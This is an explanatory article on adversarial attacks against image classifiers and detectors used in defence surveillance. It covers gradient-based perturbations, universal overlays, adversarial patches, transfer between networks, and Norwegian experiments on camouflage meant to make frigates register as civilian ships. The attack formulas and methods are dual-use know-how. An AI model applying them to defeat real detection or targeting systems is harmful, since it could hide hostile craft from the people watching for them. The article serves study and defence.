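# Adversarial vulnerability of single-sensor object classifiers in defence perception systems

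## Image classifiers in defence and the terms used to describe attacks on them

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a label, such as "fishing boat" or "tank", to an image. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through a long series of arithmetic operations. The constants in these operations, called weights, are set by training, which adjusts them gradually until the network gives the right labels for thousands of example images. Armed forces use these networks to search camera, satellite and radar imagery for ships, vehicles and aircraft, because there is far more imagery than their staff can examine. Researchers have known since about 2013 that a person can alter an image, or the object in front of the camera, so that a trained network gives the wrong label, often with a high score. Such an input is called an adversarial example. The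 problem is most serious for single-sensor classifiers, which rely on one kind of sensor, because there is no second measurement to check the label against.

### From pixels to a label

Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, studies a camera on a mast at a port entrance, which is used to pick out uncrewed attack boats among the yachts and fishing boats that use the port every day. There is little time to do this, because a boat at 40 knots covers five nautical miles in under eight minutes.

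The network receives the picture as a grid of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel for a grey image and three for a colour one. A classifier in the strict sense gives one label to the whole grid, which is of little use when the view holds a ferry, two yachts and a speedboat. The port therefore needs a detector, a network that finds the objects in a scene, draws a box round each and labels each box. Many researchers use a detector called YOLOv3. *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf) describes its three outputs for each box: the box's position and size, an "objectness" score between 0 and 1 for the presence of any object, and a probability for the class.

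The software then multiplies objectness by class probability and drops every box whose product falls below a threshold. Suppose a boat gets an objectness of 0.9 and a probability of 0.8 for "fishing boat". The product is 0.72, so with a threshold of 0.5 the boat appears on the operator's screen. If something in the image lowers the objectness to 0.3, the product falls to 0.24 and the boat disappears from the screen, even though the class probability is still 0.8.

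### What a confidence score measures

The network's last layer produces raw scores, one per class, which can be any size. A common way to turn them into confidence is the softmax function, which raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose the raw scores for a boat are 4 for "fishing boat", 2 for "sailing yacht" and 1 for "uncrewed attack boat". Raising e to each score gives 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7. Dividing each by this sum gives confidences of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the label is "fishing boat" with confidence 0.84.

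The confidence of 0.84 depends on the scale of the raw scores, so it is not necessarily an 84% chance that the boat is a fishing boat. Doubling all three scores, to 8, 4 and 2, raises the confidence to 0.98. The order of the classes stays the same, so a network with doubled scores classifies exactly the same images correctly. Ordinary training tends to enlarge the scores in this way, because the error measure it minimises keeps shrinking as the gap between the right class's score and the others grows, even when the network's label is already correct.

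Engineers have to test whether a confidence of 0.98 means that the label is right 98% of the time. They collect, say, 1,000 test images on which the network gave a confidence of about 0.98 and count the correct labels. If 850 are correct, the network is overconfident; if about 980 are, they call it well calibrated at that level. The result holds only for images like those in the test. Softmax confidences always add up to 1, so unless the designers add a class for "none of these", the network has to label a floating crane as some kind of boat, possibly with high confidence. YOLOv3 computes each class probability separately, so all of them can be low at once, but nothing guarantees that they will be low for a strange object. An input unlike anything in the training data is called an out-of-distribution input, and it can cause an error even if nobody optimised it against a network. The striped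 military trucks that appeared in Ukraine in 2026 may be an example. An attacker deliberately looks for images that the network labels wrongly with high confidence, and small changes to an image are often enough to produce them.

### What the sensors record, and what "single-sensor" means

A visible-light camera records light that objects reflect, so its images show colour, paint, pattern, shadow and haze. It records little at night. A thermal camera records infrared radiation, most of which objects emit because they are warm, so an engine deck or exhaust stands out and paint colour has little effect. Mid-wave infrared cameras also pick up some reflected sunlight by day. In synthetic aperture radar (SAR), an aircraft or satellite sends out microwave pulses and records the strength and timing of the echoes along its path, and a computer assembles the echoes into an image. Metal edges and corners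 that reflect the pulses straight back look bright, and smooth surfaces that deflect them look dark. Cloud and darkness have little effect on the image.

The method of attack depends on the sensor. A printed pattern that greatly changes a visible image may barely appear in a thermal one. To change a SAR image, an attacker has to alter how the object scatters radio waves, for instance with reflective surfaces.

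A classifier is single-sensor if its label comes from one sensor, even when the wider system carries several. The port in Reifschneider's study is an example. Its radar measures where a boat is and how it moves but gives no vessel type. The automatic identification system (AIS), a radio transponder, does broadcast a type, but the crew enters it by hand, small craft need not carry the device, and an attacker can leave it off. That leaves the camera as the only usable source for the label. *SeeCoast port surveillance* (Seibert, Rhodes and colleagues, 2006) describes a similar arrangement in the US Coast Guard's port system, which merges video with radar and AIS data into composite tracks but relies on visible and infrared cameras to classify vessels. Merging tracks improves the estimate of a vessel's position but provides no independent check on the cameras' classification.

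### What operators decide in current systems

The US Navy is installing a system similar to the port example on five of its Arleigh Burke-class destroyers. According to Naval Today's *Five Arleigh Burke-class destroyers to get AI vessel detection tech* (2026), shipboard cameras and infrared sensors detect, track and classify vessels in real time, and the bridge crew gets visual overlays and alerts for vessels on potentially dangerous courses. The crew decides how to respond. Much of this description comes from the manufacturer, Applied Intuition, as The Vanguard USA's *Navy fields Applied Intuition AI on 5 Burke destroyers* shows. Naval Today does not specify whether a vessel's label draws on both kinds of sensor or only one, so an outsider cannot tell whether this is a single-sensor classifier.

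Rahmat reports in *DSTA, Singapore navy develop AI-powered vessel-classifying tool* that the navy's tool labels a vessel in under a second, a task that can take a person 20 seconds, and alerts operators only to anomalies. This saves operators' attention, but it also means that a person might never look at a hostile boat that has an ordinary label and behaves normally.

Analysts or commanders read the output of classifiers that work on satellite imagery. Taylor (2025), in *AI-powered object detection technology to be provided to NGA by Maxar*, reports that Maxar won a contract in 2025 to detect and classify ships, aircraft, ground vehicles and railcars for the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, with results due within hours of each image. Project Maven, the Pentagon's main AI programme for targeting, scans satellite feeds for troop movements and targets and also presents a commander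 with options for a strike. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) cites a count of 300 to 500 targets a day in the US campaign against Iran, or one every three to five minutes. The Pentagon declined to comment on Maven's performance, so any estimate of how much Maven contributed to that pace is an assumption. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, disputes the claim that the programme has made targeting more accurate or reduced harm, and finds no evidence for it.

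In a Swedish demonstration in the winter of 2026, a drone searched an area for about 200 seconds, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest among its detections, flew to it and dropped an explosive. People made their decisions before the flight. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports that they set the limits of the mission and one of them pressed the start button, while a pilot stood by to take over. The limits included a map that a human had drawn, according to Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. This was a test, with no NATO order or combat use behind it. Ukrainian investigators believe that Russia already lets software choose a drone's final target in combat, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which cites the New York Times.

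A related test by the same Swedish programme shows how a wrong label can lead to a wrong distance estimate. The drone had no depth sensor, and its developers pointed out that software can calculate an object's distance from its known real size and its size in the image. Tom's Hardware does not report whether the known size comes from the label. If it does, a vehicle labelled as something twice as long will seem to be twice as far away.

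### The terms for attacks

An evasion attack changes the input when the network is in use and leaves the network itself unchanged. In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds harmful examples to the training data, which makes the trained network faulty. The experiments on ships and vehicles mostly concern evasion.

A perturbation is a small change to the input spread over many or all pixels, often too faint for a person to notice. An adversarial patch is a conspicuous pattern in one area of an object or scene, and adversarial camouflage is a pattern meant to be painted on the object itself. A computer optimises all three against a neural network. A disguise, such as a dummy crew on an attack boat, does not require this optimisation.

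Attacks can be digital or physical. A digital attack changes the image data between the sensor and the classifier, which requires access to the camera, the data link or the computer. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues for the US research organisation RAND, excludes digital attacks from its scenario, partly because an enemy already inside the network could do worse than alter pixels. A physical attack changes the object or scene that the sensor records. Many published tests fall between the two. Reifschneider's hull patches, for example, are meant for printing, but he pasted them into images by computer and never put one on a boat. Success in such a test is weaker evidence that an attack will work in rain, in glare or at different distances than success in a trial at sea.

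Two effects on a detector need separate names because defenders counter them differently. Suppression makes the detector miss the object, while relabelling leaves the object in its bounding box but gives it the wrong label. If a port also has radar, a simple presence check can raise an alarm when a suppressed boat produces a radar track with no matching camera detection. The same check would miss a relabelled boat because its camera detection still matches the radar track. Attackers may also use decoys to produce false detections until the people who review them are overwhelmed.

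Attacks are also classified by what the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model, including every weight. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge of the model, and in a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to its internals. Researchers define the last two terms differently. In van Lier and colleagues' definition, the black-box attacker sends inputs to the model and studies the outputs. In Zhang and colleagues' definition, the attacker builds a stand-in model and hopes that an attack on it will also work on the real one, an effect called transfer. Reifschneider uses "black-box" only for transfer to a different type of network and calls transfer between two sizes of the same type grey-box. Success rates reported under the same term are therefore not always comparable.

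Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures in ten classes, and it labelled 73% of unaltered images correctly. To test how much an attacker's knowledge matters, they then attacked the classifier digitally with five different levels of knowledge.

| What the attacker has | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The model itself, with all weights (white-box) | 8% |
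| The training data and the network's design | 10% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| The network's design only | 15% |
| Neither (black-box) | 18% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy. When the attacker knew nothing about the model, accuracy under attack was only ten percentage points higher, and it rose by just two more, to 20%, when the team blurred the attacker's training pictures to mimic a different sensor. The team warns that this is a toy problem, and it assumes that the attacker can alter any pixel. The same study lists high knowledge requirements among the reasons attacks are hard to carry out in the field. Still, keeping the weights secret looks like weak protection on its own, especially when developers start from public models. The Swedish programme used YOLOv8 Nano, a detector that anyone can download, in one of its tests.

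### Mean average precision

Studies of detectors usually report damage as a fall in mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 1 that measures how well a detector both places and labels its boxes. A box counts as correct if it has the right label and overlaps the true box enough. The usual measure of overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and van Lier and colleagues require 50%. For example, if the true box is 100 pixels wide and 40 high, a correctly labelled box of the same size placed 20 pixels too far to the right shares 3,200 of the 4,800 pixels covered, or 67%, and counts as correct. If it is 40 pixels too far to the right, the overlap falls to 43% and the box counts as an error.

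Now suppose that the test images contain four fishing boats and two patrol boats. The detector puts out five boxes with the label "fishing boat", here in order of confidence:

| Confidence | Correct? | Share correct so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1 of 1 |
| 0.90 | yes | 2 of 2 |
| 0.80 | no | 2 of 3 |
| 0.60 | yes | 3 of 4 |
| 0.40 | no | 3 of 5 |

Average precision is the mean, over the four real boats, of the share of detections that were correct at the point when each boat was found. Those shares are 1, 1 and 0.75, and the boat that the detector missed counts as 0, so the average precision is 0.69. If the detector finds both patrol boats without a false alarm, that class scores 1. The mAP is the mean of the two classes' scores, 0.84.

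Suppose next that an attacker hides one of the patrol boats. The patrol-boat score drops to 0.5 and the mAP to 0.59. If the attacker instead gets the same boat labelled "fishing boat" with confidence 0.85, the patrol-boat score again drops to 0.5, the wrong box lowers the fishing-boat score to 0.65, and the mAP is 0.58. The two mAP values are almost the same, although a radar could expose the first attack, while the second lets the boat pass as harmless traffic. Reifschneider avoids this problem by measuring the two outcomes separately, as the share of attacks that hide a craft the camera had detected before and the share that leave a hostile craft detected under a benign label.

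## How a small change to an image produces a confident wrong answer

A neural network that recognises ships can have millions of weights, so it is hard to see directly why a faint change to an image should alter its label. A linear model fails in a similar way and is simple enough to work through by hand. It has one weight per pixel, multiplies each pixel's brightness by its weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

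$$s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b$$

Here the *x* values are the pixels, the *w* values are the weights and *b* is the constant. Suppose the model distinguishes warships from civilian ships, and a positive score *s* means "warship". With two classes, the softmax function gives a confidence in "warship" of $1/(1+e^{-s})$.

### A linear model with 10,000 pixels

For example, a model might classify a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white) in 255 equal steps. Every weight in the model is either +0.02 or −0.02. The image shows a warship and its score is +3, so the model labels it correctly with 95% confidence.

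An attacker now changes every pixel by 8/255, or eight brightness steps, which people often fail to notice. The attacker darkens the pixels with positive weights and brightens those with negative weights, so that every change lowers the score. Each change lowers it by only 0.02 × 8/255, or about 0.0006, but all 10,000 together lower it by 6.27. The score falls from +3 to −3.27, and the model labels the warship "civilian ship" with a confidence of 96%. Four steps per pixel would have been just enough to change the label, with a score of −0.14, and the other four raise the model's confidence in the wrong label.

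Random changes of the same size barely affect the score. If the attacker tosses a coin to decide whether to brighten or darken each pixel, about half the changes raise the score and about half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The net change grows with the square root of the number of pixels, so the score typically moves by 100 × 0.0006, or about 0.06, and the confidence stays at about 95%. A navy could therefore test this model on thousands of images with ordinary camera noise and find no weakness.

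*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general form of the shift as ε*mn*, where ε is the largest change allowed per pixel, *m* is the average size of a weight and *n* is the number of pixels. The shift grows with *n* even though no pixel changes by more than ε. If the image had only 100 pixels and the weights were ten times larger, random noise would move the score as much as before. The aligned change, however, would move it by 0.63 instead of 6.27, and the confidence would drop only from 95% to 91%.

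The same team attacked a real linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. The attack raised the error rate to 99%. The images have only 784 pixels, and the attack changed each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range. People can see this change but can still read the digits.

### Finding the right direction in a deep network

In a deep network, the effect of brightening one pixel depends on all the others, so no single weight captures it. For very small changes, however, a computer can calculate how fast the network's error rises as each pixel gets brighter. The list of these rates is called the gradient. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the network's weights, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels.

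Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

In this formula, *x* is the original image, *x′* the altered one, *y* the correct label and θ the network's weights. The loss *L* is the error measure that training minimises, and it is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Its gradient with respect to the pixels is $\nabla_x L$. The sign function keeps only the direction for each pixel, +1 for brighter and −1 for darker, and ε sets the size of the change. For the linear model above, the formula gives exactly the change in the example.

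This version pushes the network towards any wrong label. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes how an attacker can aim for a particular one, such as "fishing boat" for a patrol boat, by replacing *y* with that label and subtracting the change instead of adding it. The review also reproduces the best-known example, a photograph of a panda that a network labelled "gibbon" after a change too faint to see. The change was about the size of the smallest brightness step an ordinary image file can store.

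The mistakes usually come with high confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues used a larger change on CIFAR-10 and got a network to mislabel 87% of the test images, with an average confidence of 97% in the wrong labels. As in the linear example, this happens because the attack pushes the image past the boundary between two classes, and the scores keep moving in the same direction beyond it.

A single step assumes that the slopes stay the same over the whole distance, which is only roughly true in a deep network. Projected gradient descent takes several smaller steps and recalculates the slopes after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard way to test a network. Step *k* of the attack is:

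$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(k)}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after *k* steps and α is the size of each step. *S* is the set of allowed changes, for instance up to eight brightness levels per pixel, and $\Pi$ moves any pixel past the limit back to the nearest allowed value. With a limit of eight and a step size of three, a pixel that starts at brightness 100 and keeps rising goes to 103, then 106, then 108 instead of 109.

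Mądry and colleagues tested whether an attack of this kind gets stuck at poor solutions unless it has a lucky starting point. They took five images from each of two standard datasets and ran the attack on each image from 100,000 random points within the limit. The final losses for each image were nearly the same, but the perturbations differed widely. An attacker therefore needs little luck, and a defender who learns to recognise one perturbation still faces many others. The team conjectures that no attack using only gradients will do much better, but cannot rule out rare perturbations that do more damage. A network that withstands the attack has passed a hard test but may still have adversarial examples.

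### One overlay for thousands of images

The attacks so far need a separate calculation for every image, which is awkward against a camera that records 25 images a second. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues found in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) that one fixed overlay can change the label a classifier gives most images. Their program goes through a collection of photographs one at a time. When the current overlay fails to change a photograph's label, the program adds the smallest change that will, then scales or trims the overlay to keep it within the size limit. It keeps going through the collection until the overlay works on enough of the photographs.

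The team computed overlays from 10,000 photographs in ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes, and limited the change to ten brightness steps per pixel. It then added each overlay to 50,000 other photographs. Depending on the network, the overlay changed the label of between 78% and 94% of them. These figures include photographs that the network had already labelled wrongly, so the loss of accuracy is smaller.

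An overlay built from only 500 photographs, fewer than one per class, changed more than 30% of the labels on one network. This works because the boundaries between classes run in similar directions near very different images. On another network, a random overlay changed 10% of labels, while the computed one, at the same overall strength, changed 85%. The team then collected the directions that led most directly to a boundary, and a random mixture of the 100 most important changed 38%. Most of the wrong labels came from a small number of classes, which the team suspects take up large regions of the space of possible images. The attacker does not choose these labels, so a warship might be labelled as something else that attracts attention.

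### Changes that survive a moving camera

An attacker who can only paint or print on an object has less control than one who can alter the image data directly, because distance, angle, light and camera noise change the pattern before it reaches the network. Early adversarial images often stopped working after a slight rotation or change of scale.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by including the variation in the calculation. Their method, expectation over transformation, looks for a pattern that works on average over many simulated views:

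$$\max_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[\log P\big(y_{\text{target}} \mid t(x')\big) - \lambda\, d\big(t(x'), t(x)\big)\Big]$$

In this formula, *x* is the object's original colouring and *x′* is the altered one. Each *t* is one way of viewing the object, for instance from the left in dim light, and *T* is the range of views from which the computer draws at random. *P* is the network's probability for the label the attacker wants. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the views, *d* measures how different the two colourings look, and λ sets the weight given to that difference. At every step, the computer draws a new batch of views, calculates the gradient for each and adjusts *x′* using their average.

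The team used this to colour a 3D-printed turtle so that the InceptionV3 network would label it "rifle", a label they picked at random. They photographed the turtle 100 times from varied viewpoints. The network labelled it "rifle" in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and recognised a turtle in two. It recognised an otherwise identical turtle with ordinary colours every time. The method worked less well on a baseball meant to pass for an espresso, with 59 photographs labelled "espresso", 31 given another wrong label and 10 labelled correctly.

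This was a physical attack, but the team had full access to the network, and a turtle that fits in a 3D printer is much easier to photograph well than a ship several kilometres away. The attacker also has to guess the range of views in advance, and the team found that a wider range generally requires a stronger and more visible pattern. Misleading a coastal camera in sun, rain and haze, from every side and at every distance, may require a pattern that people would easily notice.

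Adversarial patches give up on being inconspicuous from the start. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, used a variant of the same calculation but averaged over background photographs as well:

$$\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\Big[\log P\big(y_{\text{target}} \mid A(p, x, l, t)\big)\Big]$$

*p* is the patch, and *A* pastes it into the photograph *x* at position *l* after a change of size or angle *t*. Because the photograph and position vary at random, the finished patch does not depend on a particular scene. The network labelled a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence, but when the team laid a printed patch beside it, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. In a separate digital test, an ordinary picture of a toaster was much less effective than the patches. The printed patch had some effect on a phone app with a network that the team had not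 used, but only when the patch filled a large part of the picture.

Brown and colleagues think that a classifier learns to respond to the most prominent object in a picture because it can give only one label, and that the patch is more prominent than any real object. They expected a detector to mark the patch as a toaster and leave the rest of the scene alone. If that is right, a patch on a buoy beside an attack boat would add a false object without hiding the boat. Success against a classifier is therefore poor evidence that a patch would work against the detectors that ports and drones use, so researchers have to test attacks on those detectors directly.

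### Why networks are so easy to mislead

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks behave almost linearly. Engineers build them from nearly linear parts, which make training easier, and the small effects of many pixels then add up, as in the warship example. Many researchers had first suspected that the networks were too irregular, with pockets of error between the training images. Several of the team's results fit the linear explanation. A single straight step is enough to mislead most networks. When the team moved an image further in one direction, the scores changed almost in straight lines, and the wrong label persisted over a wide range. Training on images with random noise barely helped, as the networks still mislabelled 86% to 90% of attacked digits, compared with 89% without the noise. A strongly non-linear type of network, which responds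 only to inputs close to a stored example, still mislabelled 55% of attacked digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was just 1%. That type learned too poorly to be a practical replacement.

Linearity explains how tiny changes to an image add up to a large change in the network's output, but not why the network's weights respond to patterns people cannot see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, say that those patterns help to predict the label. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number. If *y* is +1 for warships and −1 for civilian ships, the feature is useful when the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) is above zero. It is robust when the average stays above zero even after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image.

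Suppose the outline of a gun turret gives an average score of 0.5 for the correct class, and an attacker can lower that score by 0.1. The outline is still useful at 0.4. A faint texture in the paint might also give an average score of 0.5, but if the attacker can lower it by 1, it falls to −0.5 and points to the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards both features equally because the training data contains no attacks.

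To test whether such fragile features exist in real images, the team faintly altered each training picture until a network assigned it a randomly chosen class, then stored it with that class as its label. A picture of a ship, for example, might be stored as "truck". They then trained a new network from scratch on the altered pictures. Nearly all the labels looked wrong to a person, yet the new network correctly labelled 63% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test pictures, where guessing would give 10%. In a stricter version, all pictures of a given class received the same wrong label, so that a network relying on visible shapes would learn the wrong answers. The network trained on these pictures still labelled 44% of the test pictures correctly. The faint changes must therefore have contained information that also holds for normal pictures.

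The two explanations imply different fixes. Engineers would need different networks if linearity is the main cause, but they could also change the training data if the cause is fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues have some evidence that changing the data works. They rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features used by a network that had gone through adversarial training, in which developers train a network on attacked images. Ordinary training on the rebuilt images produced a network with considerable resistance to attack, although the method still depended on adversarial training to create those images.

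Critics accept the experiment but dispute how much it explains. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who built adversarial examples that carry no useful features, so some attacks exploit plain defects. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the fragile features are as useful as ordinary ones. If they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. According to *On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023), which reviews the dispute, these features work when a network learns from labels but do poorly when it learns without labels or has to move to a new task. People are probably not completely blind to these features either. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed the labels a computer had given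 to adversarial images and did better than chance on most of them.

More recent theory, in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025), starts from the fact that many networks must represent more classes or concepts than they have dimensions. One common ImageNet network reduces each picture to 512 numbers, which it uses to distinguish 1,000 classes. It gives each class a direction in this 512-dimensional space, but 1,000 directions cannot all be at right angles, so evidence for one class also changes the scores of others. If the directions for "yacht" and "frigate" overlap by 0.3, one unit of evidence for a yacht adds 0.3 to the frigate's score. These effects stay small in natural images because few features are active together, but an attacker can activate many at once.

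Stevinson and colleagues tested a network on an artificial task where the correct answer was always known. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attacks failed. When it had fewer, attacks succeeded and closely followed the direction predicted from the overlaps between classes. The evidence from real images is more mixed. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual attack patterns was 0.89 when the team squeezed ten classes into two dimensions, but only 0.16 with ten dimensions. The team claims that overlap is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, but not that it is necessary. There is little need to squeeze classes together in a port classifier with a dozen vessel types, so overlap between classes may matter less there, although other features inside the network could still overlap.

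In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) consider all the images, including meaningless ones, that a network gives a particular label with more than 90% confidence, and estimate how many independent directions these images vary in. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, and for an ordinary network the confident images of each class vary in about 3,060 directions, while natural pictures of a class vary in only 10 to 20. The images that a network confidently calls "cat" fill nearly the whole space, so a picture of a truck is bound to be close to some of them. Across 18 networks, those whose confident images varied in fewer directions were harder to attack, as the theory predicts.

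The team made its sample images by changing random noise until the network classified it with high confidence. The estimate may therefore describe the noisy part of the space better than the regions around real photographs. The comparison of 18 networks also does not show whether lower dimension makes a network robust or whether robust training produces both the lower dimension and the robustness.

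### Why an attack on one network works on another

Attackers without access to a military network have to build their attack on a stand-in. The universal overlays give a good idea of how well this works, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried each one on six networks:

| Network used to compute the overlay | Labels changed on that network | Labels changed on the five others |
|---|---|---|
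| VGG-F | 94% | 42–72% |
| CaffeNet | 93% | 40–74% |
| GoogLeNet | 79% | 39–46% |
| VGG-16 | 78% | 56–73% |
| VGG-19 | 78% | 54–74% |
| ResNet-152 | 84% | 46–51% |

Every overlay was less effective on other networks, but each still changed at least 39% of labels. Attacks between VGG-16 and VGG-19, which have closely related designs, were among the most effective. However, all six networks were built for the same ImageNet task, and a network trained on a navy's own pictures of ships might differ more from any public network than these six differ from one another.

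On the linear view, attacks transfer because networks trained for the same task come to resemble the same linear classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial digits with a deep network and gave them to a simple linear model. When both models misclassified a digit, they gave the same wrong answer 85% of the time. Such agreement would be unlikely if each model's errors were scattered at random. A strongly non-linear network agreed with the deep network only 54% of the time when both of those were wrong.

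Ilyas and colleagues think adversarial examples transfer because networks trained on similar pictures learn the same fragile features. They used one network to make the pictures with seemingly wrong labels, then trained five types of network on them. The types that learned most from these pictures were also the ones that the first network's adversarial examples fooled most often. Nakkiran's result fits this explanation, since his attacks without useful features did not transfer.

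Stevinson and colleagues could control how often attacks transferred between networks in their artificial task. When the inputs were unrelated, each newly trained network arranged its features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. The rate rose to 98% when strong correlations in the data forced all networks into nearly the same arrangement. This supports the idea that networks learn similar things from similar data, which both the linear and feature accounts require, but it doesn't favour either account. It also suggests that the training data could matter more to an attacker than the weights. Zhang and colleagues' toy test for RAND suggests otherwise, as attackers without the data did almost as much damage as those who had it.

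An attacker may also prefer a stand-in network that has been hardened by adversarial training. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that perturbations made on such networks transfer better than those made on ordinary ones. The proposed reason is that hardened networks respond to more general features, which other networks also use. Ordinary networks tend to focus on small regions of the image, and attacks made on them mostly transfer only to closely related networks. Publishing a hardened model could therefore help attackers target other models.

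### Unfamiliar inputs that nobody optimised

Goodfellow and colleagues tested how a network trained only on handwritten digits handles out-of-distribution inputs by giving it 10,000 images of random noise. For 98% of the images, it gave some digit a confidence above 50%, with an average confidence of 93%. The softmax function was partly responsible. When the team instead computed a separate probability for each digit, as YOLOv3 does for its classes, the share fell only to 68%.

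These errors differ from an attack in that nobody chooses the resulting label. In a similar test with CIFAR-10, the network classified half of the noise images it got wrong as frogs, and none as ships, trucks or aircraft. Similarly, someone who covers a military truck in an odd pattern without access to any model may well make the network fail, but cannot tell in advance whether it will label the truck a bus or a different military vehicle. By contrast, after a single gradient step towards a chosen class, the network gave a noise image the intended label about 75% of the time, on average over the ten classes.

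A wrong label on an unusual object is therefore not enough to show that someone attacked the network. Investigators can compare the pattern on the object with random patterns of the same contrast and coverage. If the random patterns mislead the network just as often, the object is probably unfamiliar to it. If the original misleads the network far more often, as the universal overlay did (85% against 10%), somebody probably optimised it, perhaps on a different network.

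The difference also affects the remedy. After Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on random noise, it no longer classified such noise as digits, and its accuracy on real digits did not fall. But one gradient step applied to the noise made the network misclassify it again. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues got a similar result when they retrained a network on images with universal overlays. A newly computed overlay still changed 76% of the network's labels, down from 94%, and a second round of retraining brought no further improvement.

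## Norwegian tests of camouflage that makes frigates register as civilian ships

In 2019 and 2020, researchers at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI) tried to design paint patterns that would make a neural network classify a frigate as a civilian ship. They wanted to protect warships from weapons that use cameras to recognise targets. The experiments are also relevant to operators of such classifiers because they test whether a warship can pass as harmless traffic. Using radar only to confirm that a ship is present would not catch this error.

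*Adversarial camouflage for naval vessels* (Aurdal, Løkken and colleagues, 2019) began the work with two networks. One learned to distinguish military from civilian ships, and the other learned to draw patterns over parts of a ship so that the classifier would fail. The team found the patterns very effective. *Robustness of adversarial camouflage (AC) for naval vessels* (Løkken, Brattli and colleagues, April 2020) tested how much degradation the patterns could withstand. *Investigating robustness of adversarial camouflage (AC) for naval vessels* (Løkken, Aurdal and colleagues, September 2020) tested whether a pattern made against one network also works on others.

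### How the team made the patterns

The September study used greyscale photographs from a website where ship enthusiasts post pictures of ships in port, near land and at sea. The team built two training sets from them. The broad set had 68,000 civilian and 25,000 military images. For the military images, the team chose mostly ships still in service, such as frigates, corvettes and landing ships, and left out types that civilians also use. The narrow set had 1,800 images of frigates and 1,800 of cruise ships.

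The team used these images to train seven classifiers, all of a standard design called ResNet. It trained versions with 18, 34 and 50 layers on each set, and a version with 101 layers on the narrow set only. All seven met the requirement of no more than three errors in labelling 191 photographs of frigates and cruise ships. The test included no tankers or trawlers, so it does not measure how accurately the broad classifiers label most civilian ships.

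Next, the researchers took 500 photographs of frigates and hand-marked the areas of each ship where a pattern could go. These areas were filled by a generator, a neural network that produces images instead of labels. To imitate paint, the software blended the pattern into the photograph at 90% opacity and slightly blurred the edges. Where a white stripe (brightness 1) covers a mid-grey hull (0.5), the blended pixel has a brightness of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.95.

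The classifier then scored the blended photograph, and the software adjusted the generator's weights to raise the score for "civilian". A common way to write such an objective is:

$$\min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[-\log p_{\text{civ}}\big((1-0.9\,m)\,x + 0.9\,m\,g\big)\Big]$$

Here *x* is a frigate photograph, *g* is the pattern, *m* is 1 inside the marked area and 0 outside it, and $p_{\text{civ}}$ is the classifier's confidence in "civilian". The penalty is 3.0 when that confidence is 0.05 and 0.05 when it is 0.95. The average runs over many photographs, so the pattern has to work on frigates in general, like the universal overlays of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues but confined to the ship.

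The team calls this arrangement a generative adversarial network. Normally the two networks in such a pair train against each other, but here the classifiers stayed fixed. The experiments therefore do not test an obvious countermeasure, which is to photograph a painted ship and add the pictures to the classifier's training data.

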